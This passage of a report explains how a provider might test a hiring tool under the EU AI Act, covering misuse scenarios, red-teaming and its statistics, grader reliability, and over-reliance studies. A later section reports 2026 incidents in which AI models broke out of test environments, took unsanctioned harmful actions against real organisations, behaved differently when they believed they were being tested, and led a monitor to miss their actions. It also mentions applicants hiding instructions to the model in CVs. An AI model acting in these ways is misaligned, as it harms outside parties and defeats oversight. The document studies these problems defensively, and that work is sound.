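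The catalogue has only one entry on misuse, "unwanted misuse", which is traced to the transparency rule in Article 13 and doesn't specify who misuses what. Schnitzer and colleagues left out the recitals, including recital 65's passage on predictable human behaviour. The raters' agreement on which requirements concern AI risks was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which only just reaches the conventional threshold for "substantial". Nobody has yet tried the catalogue on a real system or compared it systematically with other lists, and the researchers call it a minimum set. It is still useful for the last step of STPA, because entries such as automation bias and insufficient skill among overseers are common reasons why a person fails to correct a machine.

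A completed checklist doesn't show that a provider has searched well for foreseeable misuse. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks that an assessor can carry out. It classes risk identification as a process control, so the assessor confirms that the provider followed a structured procedure. A provider could pass that check even if its list of misuses was poor. The paper names no method for finding misuse, and it deliberately leaves out sector standards such as ISO 14971.

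### Eight scenarios for the ranking tool

STPA suits the ranking tool because most of the tool's likely misuses involve an employer, a recruiter and other software together. The loss to prevent is that of an applicant's fair chance at a job. The hazard is that an employer rejects an applicant because of a ranking that is unreliable for that person or that no trained recruiter has reviewed.

The control structure has several levels. The employer decides what the tool is for and what to connect it to. The recruiter writes the job description, starts the ranking, reviews it, and invites or rejects applicants. The tool ranks applicants using the information in their files.

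Applying Thomas's four kinds of hazardous action to the ranking, the review and the rejections yields six scenarios. The last step of STPA, identifying causes, adds two more in which the tool works from distorted information.

The scores are judgements about an invented product, and a real provider should base its own on evidence from logs and interviews. Likelihood runs from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), as in the London study, and covers a year of use across all the provider's customers. The severity scale differs from that study's, which ends in "catastrophic" and suits patients better than job applicants. A severity of 3 means that one or two people lose a fair chance at a job. A 4 means that several people do, or that someone does because of age, origin or another protected characteristic. A 5 means that many people do, across successive vacancies, until someone notices the problem.

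| Rank | Scenario | How STPA leads to it | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employer's email program rejects everyone who scores below 60 before a recruiter has looked | Rejection comes too early | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | A recruiter treats the ranking as a decision and rejects everyone outside the top ten unread | Review doesn't happen | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | An employer loads CVs in Polish, which the tool doesn't support | Ranking is unsafe for these files | 4 | 4 |
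| 4= | An employer uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs | Ranking is unsafe for this work | 3 | 4 |
| 4= | A recruiter words the job description so that older applicants sink | Someone distorts the tool's instructions | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | An applicant hides instructions to the language model in a CV | Someone distorts the tool's data | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | A manager runs colleagues' CVs through the unchanged tool to decide on a promotion | Ranking is unsafe for this decision | 3 | 3 |
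| 8 | A recruiter fills a new post from the ranking for a similar, earlier one | Ranking stays in use too long | 2 | 3 |

Some of these are legally debatable as misuse, the hidden instructions above all, but the provider needs to know about them in any case.

The table ranks scenarios by severity and uses likelihood only to order those of equal severity. Many companies would instead multiply the two scores, which would give the Polish CVs 16 points and the email program 15, reversing their order. Shebl and colleagues explain that such products mean little because the scores only show order. The step from 3 to 4 needn't be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2.

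Putting severity first also has a drawback, because a rare disaster will always rank above an injustice that happens every day. A practical argument for it is that, according to the FDA, the probability of use errors is very difficult to determine and severity is a more meaningful guide. Whichever ranking it uses, a provider should not read much into the difference between fourth and sixth place, given how far the radiotherapy staff disagreed.

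The table omits the landlord who chooses tenants because the questions were about a control structure that contains an employer and applicants but no landlord. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider unintended but foreseeable users as well. The software company's sales staff may already know of such users from demonstration requests by people who weren't hiring.

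## What can red-teaming and other misuse tests show?

Once the software company has listed the foreseeable misuses of its ranking tool, it has to find out what happens when people misuse the tool, and three kinds of test can help. In a scripted scenario test, the company gives the tool inputs prepared in advance. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the tool fail and adapt as they go. In an experiment with ordinary users, people do a realistic task with the tool, and nobody asks them to make it fail.

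The three tests can give quite different results for the same product. NIST, the US standards agency, used all of them in a pilot called ARIA (NIST, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, which planned meals, gave travel advice or answered questions about TV series without revealing the plot. The table shows NIST's example risk scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the riskiest.

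| Application | Scripted questions | Red-teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did a different job, so scores can be compared only within a row, and only roughly, because the last two columns include the testers' own opinions. Still, a provider that had tested the travel adviser only with scripted questions would have thought it had few faults. The meal planner got its worst score on the scripted questions, perhaps because they included awkward requests that few people make, such as a barbecue menu for someone with coeliac disease.

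### Scripted scenario tests

To test what happens when an employer loads CVs in Polish, the company could take 200 English CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged, translate them, and have the tool rank both versions against the same job description. It would then count how many well-qualified applicants drop out of the top ten in Polish, and how often the tool warns the recruiter that it doesn't support the language. The company should set the pass mark before running the test, as with any test under Article 9(8).

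A script can also cover the software around the tool. The riskiest scenario on the company's list involved an email program that rejects everyone who scores below 60. A tester could connect such a program to a copy of the tool, run invented applications through it and check whether any rejection goes out before a recruiter has opened the application.

People who know the work should write the scripts. A recruiter knows what a hurried job description looks like, and a Polish speaker can tell whether a translated CV reads like a real one. Some of the writers should not have helped build the safeguards, since developers tend to test for problems they have already solved.

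A misuse test shows little if its inputs don't represent real misuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to test whether language models refuse harmful requests. Ten of them concerned political activities. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules in only one of these cases, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier researchers had treated the high rate of answers in this category as a sign of weak safeguards. A script on age discrimination would have the same flaw if its job descriptions merely asked for experience with a certain program, which an employer may have good reason to want.

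Passing a scripted test supports a claim about the misuse in the script and about very similar inputs. Because a language model's answers vary, the company should run each case several times (a later section covers how many). Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible. But the company can give the tool exactly the same inputs after a change, so scripted tests are the best of the three for checking whether a repair worked.

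### Red-teaming by people and programs

Red-teamers are given a goal and choose their own way to reach it. In its pilot, NIST told them to make the meal planner suggest food that the user couldn't eat or withhold recipes that it should have given. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. NIST also asked whether anything harmful had happened outside the scenario. That question may be the most useful for a provider, because the answer can reveal a misuse that the provider hadn't listed.

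For the ranking tool, one team might play an unqualified applicant who wants to reach the top ten. Another might play an employer who wants younger staff but can't say so in the job description. The first team needs security skills, while the second needs recruiters and people who know how employers discriminate in practice, because a security expert might not notice that a harmless-looking phrase lowers older applicants' rankings. Besides counting successes, the testers should record how each successful attempt affected the honest applicants in the same batch.

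In spring 2025, Gray Swan AI ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' rules in a month. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools, in fields such as finance and healthcare, and ran them on 22 language models from eight developers. Programs judged the attempts first, and experts from the institute could decide appeals.

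Participants succeeded in more than 62,000 attempts, about 3% of the total, and every model broke every kind of rule that the organisers tested. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they attacked it through material that it read, such as a document. The 27.1% rate is more worrying for a tool that reads strangers' CVs.

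The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 tries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked in the competition, so an ordinary applicant would succeed much less often. The models date from early 2025, and the rates for current ones could be quite different.

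Programs can make far more attempts than people, and they seem to succeed more often. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 security puzzles involving language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it in 69.5% of cases, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The comparison isn't quite fair, because users chose their own method and skilled users were probably more likely to automate. The researchers also counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so it is hard to separate the effect of automation from that of persistence. On some puzzles that called for creativity, users who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who automated.

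*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two general reasons for caution when comparing human testers with automated attacks. Human testers range from experts to beginners, so their average result is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Each extra attempt also takes a person time, whereas a program can easily make many more.

People and programs also find different failures. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that programs find effective but unnatural-looking inputs that people often miss, while people have invented approaches that automated methods don't produce on their own. The same paper reports that the most capable language models, when used as attackers, match experienced human red-teamers. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people develop the strategies and programs carry them out, which seems sensible for the ranking tool too.

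A successful attack proves that the tool can fail in a certain way. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming, which they call an "existence proof", but object to comparing success rates that measure different things. In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method got 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the older method got a single final try. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

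A provider that reports a success rate should say how many tries the red-teamers had and what counted as one success. The rate still doesn't predict how many applicants will manage to cheat, because the red-teamers aren't a sample of applicants.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Researchers often use a program, which may be a language model, to judge whether each attempt succeeded, because there are thousands of answers to read. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

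They then gave the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two models, to eight automated graders. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. The first model looked more vulnerable under one grader, though that difference could be due to chance, and the second looked more vulnerable under another. One researcher read all the answers and saw little difference between the models.

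All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers and split on the other 112. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and concluded that on average they did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another grader had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that almost any program recognises. The finding is therefore about difficult cases, which are the ones where a provider needs help.

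Graders can overstate or understate how often a model fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders exaggerated the success of many attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person read 618 answers, most of them hard to grade, and found 494 failures. The automated grader had caught 342 of them. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 answers and found that the grader had missed 26 violations and wrongly reported 10.

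Some answers have no clear verdict. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people sorted 240 answers, many of them chosen because graders disagreed about them. After settling their differences, the pair still considered 108 answers ambiguous. Of the other 132, one grader agreed with the pair on 102 and another on 103.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort a success rate. Let *a* be the true share of attacks that succeed, *t* the share of successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured success rate will be *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*). Suppose that 2% of attacks on the ranking tool succeed, and that the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%, which is more than three times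 the true rate. The error is this large because successes are so rare that even a few false alarms per hundred answers outnumber them.

The company can avoid this problem for many of its tests, because anyone can check whether an unqualified applicant reached the top ten. It needs a grader to judge text, such as whether the explanation beside a score hints at the applicant's age. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, checking the grader against a small sample that people have labelled, and seeing whether the conclusion holds with a second grader. The people who label the sample also need a clear standard. In 111 of the 741 uncalibrated judgements in NIST's pilot, the annotator couldn't tell whether the application had broken its rules.

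### Over-reliance

Red-teaming shows little about the second scenario in the company's list, in which a recruiter treats the ranking as a decision, because nobody attacks the tool and it works as its makers intended. It also shows little about automation bias, as when recruiters open every file but always agree with the ranking. If the instructions call for an independent judgement, this over-reliance is also a foreseeable misuse.

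To measure over-reliance, a provider has to watch people make decisions. The provider gives them a realistic task, varies the AI's advice at random, keeps everything else the same and compares their choices. The participants shouldn't know what the experiment is about.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran such an experiment at the University of Washington with 528 people in the United States. For each job, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two of them Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth, who lacked the qualifications, helped to disguise the purpose of the experiment and to identify participants who weren't paying attention.

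Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as coming from an AI system. For some participants, the bias followed common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for low-paid ones. For the rest, the bias was reversed. This made six conditions. The researchers excluded inattentive choices and some rounds with faulty advice, which left 1,526 decisions.

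The table shows the results for well-paid jobs. A participant favoured white candidates by choosing both of them and one of the other two.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
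| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted severe bias about one time in ten. They showed no sign of resisting moderate bias, which the researchers had modelled on the behaviour of real language models. For low-paid jobs, they went along with severe bias about 85% of the time. Even people who said afterwards that the advice was poor had been influenced by it, so a provider can't rely on recruiters' own reports of whether they judge independently.

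The remedies are less certain. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, and such tests might help in company training. However, none of the pairwise comparisons behind this trend was statistically significant in the paper.

The experiment is limited evidence about recruiters. The researchers didn't select participants for hiring experience, and no real applicant lost a job. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. People might resist the advice more if it favored a worse candidate.

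Professional experience may not solve the problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The 55% figure can't be compared with the 90% in Washington because the tasks differed too much.

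Such a result is evidence about people like the participants, using a similar screen under similar time pressure. The company would need to run its own version with recruiters from its customers' offices, its real review screen and some deliberately wrong rankings. It could then measure how many of those errors recruiters correct, and whether a new screen helps them correct more. NIST expects large tests with ordinary users to show how often an interaction causes harm and who is harmed. Red-teamers can't supply those figures because they aren't using the product normally.

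### The criticism that red-teaming tests the wrong thing

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems and people around them. Red-teaming began in military war games as a way to question plans. In their view, AI companies have reduced it to attacking something they have already built.

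Under one proposal, red teams would test both the model, much as they do now, and the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, they would ask whether the task needs AI at all. At the design stage, they would ask how people might game the system or come to rely on it too much. Engineers would work with policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system operates.

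The criticism applies to most of the research on graders and success rates, which measures whether a model produces text it should have refused to produce. The company could see a perfect score on such tests and still learn nothing about recruiters who skip the review.

Defenders of current practice can point to Zou and colleagues, who tested agents with their own tools, data and rules, which is closer to testing a system than a bare model. But the tools were simulated, and the competition had no equivalent of the hurried recruiter. Defenders can also argue that narrow tests are easier to repeat, and that one successful attack is worth knowing about even if it doesn't show what would happen in the employer's office.

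A more serious objection is that red-teaming in this wide sense becomes another name for risk management, which Article 9 already requires. If a provider records a workshop about its business plan as "red-teaming", an authority can't tell from the file whether anybody attacked the tool. Majumdar and colleagues partly accept the need for a distinction, since they recommend pairing red-teaming with other kinds of testing. They also admit that their proposal depends on organisational changes and on tools that still need to be developed, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

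They are right about what needs testing, whatever it is called. The company would learn more about the ranking tool by testing it with 20 recruiters working to a deadline than by running another thousand attacks on the language model.

### When a test finds nothing

One successful attack proves that a tool can fail in a certain way, but the tool may still have that weakness after any number of unsuccessful attacks. Mulla and colleagues studied 30 puzzles, and users solved every one at least once, so each had a weakness that somebody could find. Yet only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, and 41% of users never solved a puzzle. If a company had hired one of those users as its tester, it would have received a report of no weaknesses in a system that had one.

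Persistence made a large difference. Users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried, even though nearly all their individual attempts failed. Half of the users made no more than 18 attempts in total. One tester's failure to find a weakness therefore proves little. These figures don't show how many weaknesses an ordinary product has, because the company designed the puzzles to be solvable.

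A clean result can also mean that the grader missed failures or that the testers never thought of the right misuse. The company can say only that these testers, with this much time and knowledge, found no failure of this kind in this version. The result is stronger evidence if the same testers found faults that the company had planted to test them.

### After a change of model

If the company replaces its language model with a newer version from the same developer, the failures it found in the old version are more likely to carry over than the passes. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer, and that they also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition. The company should therefore test the new version against every attack that has ever succeeded.

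Even if those attacks now fail, the new version may have weaknesses of its own. The developer may also have trained it on published attacks, so it could pass the old test without being much safer. Partly to prevent this, Zou and colleagues planned to score models on a private leaderboard and update it through future competitions. They also found no strong link between capability and robustness, so a more capable model is not necessarily more robust.

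The old grader may not suit the new model either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. If the failure rate falls after an update, people should label a sample of the new answers before the company claims an improvement.

Srivastava and colleagues advise repeating red-teaming whenever the structure of an application changes. For the ranking tool, such changes would include a new model, a new data connection or new permissions. Findings about over-reliance may remain valid longer, because they depend more on the recruiters and the screen than on the model. But if a new model writes more persuasive explanations beside its scores, recruiters may check them less, and the company would have to repeat the over-reliance experiment too.

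A company that accesses its model over the internet might not know that the model has changed. Its written agreement with the model's developer under Article 25(4) is a good place to require notice of every update, early enough to rerun the tests before employers start using the new version.

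## How can interaction with the environment be tested?

The software company has to deliberately change the ranking tool's surroundings, for example by leaving end dates blank in a database, to find out how the changes affect the tool. It can alter one input in a laboratory, use the tool in a real office, or do something in between. Tests closer to real use reveal more kinds of interaction, but they make it harder to find the cause of a failure and to protect the people affected.

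### Changed inputs

The simplest test changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. The company ranks 400 applications, replaces the word "present" with a blank in every end date, and ranks them again. A blank date doesn't make anyone better or worse at the job, so if the top ten changes, something is wrong, and the company can tell this without knowing who the best applicants are.

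The company first has to rank the unchanged files several times to measure the model's normal variation. If the top ten differs by one name on average between identical runs, and by four once the dates are blank, only the difference of three names counts against the tool.

For text, Tamponi and colleagues distinguish changes to characters, words and sentences. In a CV, these could be typing errors, "led" in place of "managed", and a rewritten personal statement. They recommend comparing the system's performance under each change with its performance under standard conditions, and tolerating less deterioration where mistakes do more harm.

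A test of distribution shift uses real data from a different setting. The company might reserve one employer's applications, or the most recent year's, for testing only, which imitates a new customer. Experienced recruiters then have to judge these applications independently, because there is no earlier ranking to compare with. The result is more realistic but harder to explain, because CVs from Warsaw, for example, differ from London ones in layout, job titles and qualifications all at once. The company may learn that the tool does worse on them without learning why.

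Both tests treat the environment as a pile of files. No recruiter or other program reacts to the ranking.

### Combinations of conditions

A blank date might do little harm in a digital CV and a lot in a scanned one. The company therefore needs to test conditions together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Take six conditions with three values each:

| Condition | First value | Second value | Third value |
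|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Plain text | Two columns | Scan |
| Language | English | French | German |
| End date of current job | "Present" | Blank | Date in the future |
| Applications in the batch | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Length of job description | One paragraph | One page | Five pages |
| Order of the files | By date | By surname | Random |

Testing every combination of the six conditions would take 3⁶ = 729 batches. Pairwise testing requires only that every two values from different conditions occur together in at least one batch. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, so there are 135 in total. Each batch covers 15 of them, one per pair, so the company needs at least 135 / 15 = 9 batches. Some combinations inevitably repeat, so 9 batches aren't enough, but a well-chosen set of 12 covers all 135.

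Those 12 batches can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values appear together, such as a blank date in a scanned German CV. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six conditions and 27 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 540 combinations in total. Each batch contains 20 of them, so 12 batches cover at most 240, or 44%. Covering them all would take at least 27 batches.

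*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives some reason to accept the smaller set. In the four kinds of software studied, one or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. But that was conventional software, and a language model may be sensitive to subtler combinations. Full pairwise coverage is also limited to the conditions in the table, so if the tool mishandles CVs with photographs, none of the 729 batches would reveal it.

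### Faults in connected software

In fault injection, testers deliberately break something around the system. Buscemi and colleagues include it among their checks for Article 15, using controlled faults in an environment that resembles real operation. They also list stress tests, which use extreme loads or unusual cases, and checks that the provider can detect gradual changes in its data.

The company would connect a copy of the tool to copies of an employer's database and email program, fill the database with invented applicants, and record how the systems normally behave. It would then introduce one fault at a time. For example, the database might drop a field, the language model might take a minute to answer, or the connection might fail after 250 of 400 files. For each fault, testers would record whether the tool detects it, whether the tool keeps running, and whether the recruiter finds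 out.

The broken connection is the most dangerous of these if the tool ranks the 250 files it has and displays a normal-looking list. The other 150 applicants then have no chance, and nothing on the screen shows that they exist. A sensible pass criterion would be that the tool shows no ranking until it has accounted for every file.

How well fault injection works depends largely on which faults the testers choose. The list of interfaces that Annex IV requires and customers' past support requests are good places to start. The method works best for sudden failures that leave a trace and is poorly suited to harm that builds up over months.

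### Simulation

A simulation can cover those months in minutes. The company writes a program that generates applicants, passes them to the tool or a simplified model of it, applies a rule for how recruiters choose, and feeds the results into the next round.

The earlier example of a feedback loop was a small simulation of this kind, in which the tool learned from its own shortlists. Suppose instead that the tool never changes, and that applicants with a career break remain 0.8 times as likely to be shortlisted as the others. As people with a break hear about this, 10% fewer of them apply each quarter. In the first quarter, 2,000 people from each group apply, and those with a break get 44 of the 100 places. By the fifth, 2,000 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1,312 of them apply, and they get 100 × (0.8 × 1,312) / (0.8 × 1,312 + 2,000) ≈ 34 places. The employer's shortlists become less balanced even though the tool's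 bias hasn't changed.

The 10% is invented, and the result depends on it. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, so the company would need data from real employers before it could treat the 34 as a forecast. The exercise is still useful if the company learns from it which figure to collect.

To test an AI agent, testers build a simulated workplace with a fake inbox, calendar and web, and let the agent act in it. Such a test depends on two further assumptions, both of which failed in 2026: that the agent can't get out of the simulation, and that it behaves the same inside as it would outside.

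### Tests that reached real systems

The 2026 incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where developers and public institutes ask a model to break into a practice target. The barriers around the tests failed in different ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models gained access to real companies' systems. In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world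 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated.

These models were attempting offensive tasks with their usual cyber safeguards off, which is very different from ranking CVs. But a recruitment agent could cause harm during a test without any hacking skill. If its email account were left connected, it could send rejections to real people.

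AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Telling an agent that it is offline therefore doesn't count as isolation. The company should block outside connections at a point the agent can't change, and use invented applicants and accounts that don't work elsewhere. Before each run, it should check the block by trying to reach an outside address. Anthropic has introduced monitors that stop a test when a model probes the barrier or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

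Good records also matter. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Models that doubt whether a setting is real

In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer evidence. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

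Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever a model took such an action, it had first said that at least part of the setting was fake. This time it was right, so the result is hard to interpret. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't predict how often it occurs in ordinary use.

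*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated and nobody will get hurt. In AISI's own simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems. The recommendation is convincing because Mythos 5 had also reasoned that the setting was simulated when the people were real.

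Other models behave better when they think they are being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, the figures were 57% and 53%. The results come from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), points out that Anthropic found signs that test awareness influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how the behaviour changed.

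A test can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the provider can't assume which. To check, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants could run the same test twice. The first version would use applicants with names like "Test Person 14" and CVs that differ only in a date. The second would scatter the same differences among 400 realistic applications. If career breaks affect the rankings differently in the two versions, the provider should trust neither result until it knows why. If the results agree, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both as tests.

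### Several AI systems together

Two AI systems can each work well alone but fail together. Anthropic found an example when it checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. The monitor, itself a language model, read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

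A provider can test for such effects by connecting the systems as they would be connected in use, swapping one at a time and comparing the results. For the ranking tool, the company could invent 100 applicants and have three CVs written for each from the same facts, one by a person and one by each of two chatbots. No version should rank much higher than the others. If one chatbot's CVs do rank much higher, perhaps because it shares a language model with the tool, the company has found a problem that testing either product alone would have missed.

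It should also mix the three versions in one batch. A tool might treat a batch written entirely by one chatbot fairly but favour that chatbot's CVs when they compete with human-written ones.

The number of combinations is again a problem. Five chatbots, three scheduling agents and two email programs make 30 chains, although 15 are enough to cover every pair of products. A chatbot's developer may also update it the day after the test, and applicants will use products the company has never heard of.

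### Tests with users

The over-reliance experiments described earlier vary the AI's advice to see how far people follow it. Another kind of user study tests whether people do better with the system. Two studies from medicine show why testing the system alone can't establish this.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the situations directly to the language models behind the chatbots.

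| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group, and they did worse at naming conditions. The transcripts suggest two reasons. Many people left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, the user often didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. A provider that had tested only the models would have missed both problems.

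The researchers also had language models play the patients, and these simulated patients did better than the real participants. A company that tests its system with simulated recruiters may therefore overestimate how well the system works with real ones.

Users are only partly responsible for the gap between the rows. The models received the complete description when tested alone, but had to get it from the participants when used as chatbots. The participants were also playing a role, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all came out in spring 2024, more than two and a half years ago. Newer models may ask better questions, which would narrow the gap, but only another study with people could show that.

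The second study shows people and AI working well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked.

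Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to interim results. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings and often mean that the screening missed something. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer, but that difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which was enough to meet the trial's aim of showing that screening with AI wasn't appreciably worse.

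The trial tested a whole procedure, in which the software changed both what the radiologists saw and how many of them looked. The software's accuracy on stored images therefore couldn't have predicted the result. Because the scores and marks were tested together, the trial also doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It used one company's software in one country, so a clinic with different equipment or less experienced radiologists might get a different result.

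Such evidence takes years to produce. The first women joined in April 2021 and the full results appeared in January 2026, so the software tested was about five years old by then. That delay is acceptable for mammography software that keeps the same design, but the provider of a hiring tool whose language model changes twice a year will have to rely on smaller studies that it can repeat.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

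Most of the tests so far need no permission under the AI Act. Article 2(8), which Osborne Clarke's redline reproduces, exempts testing before a system goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, for which Article 60 sets strict rules:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
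- The provider registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent in advance. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can demand that the provider delete their data.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

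The consent rule has an exception for law enforcement, where asking for consent would sometimes defeat the purpose of the test. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage that the test causes.

Two of these conditions are hard to meet for the ranking tool. Consent must be freely given, but an applicant who wants the job may be afraid to refuse. The employer would have to offer a normal review by a recruiter to anyone who declines, and convince applicants that declining won't count against them. Applicants who consent may then differ from those who don't. If people with career breaks distrust the tool and opt out, the trial will reveal little about how the tool treats them.

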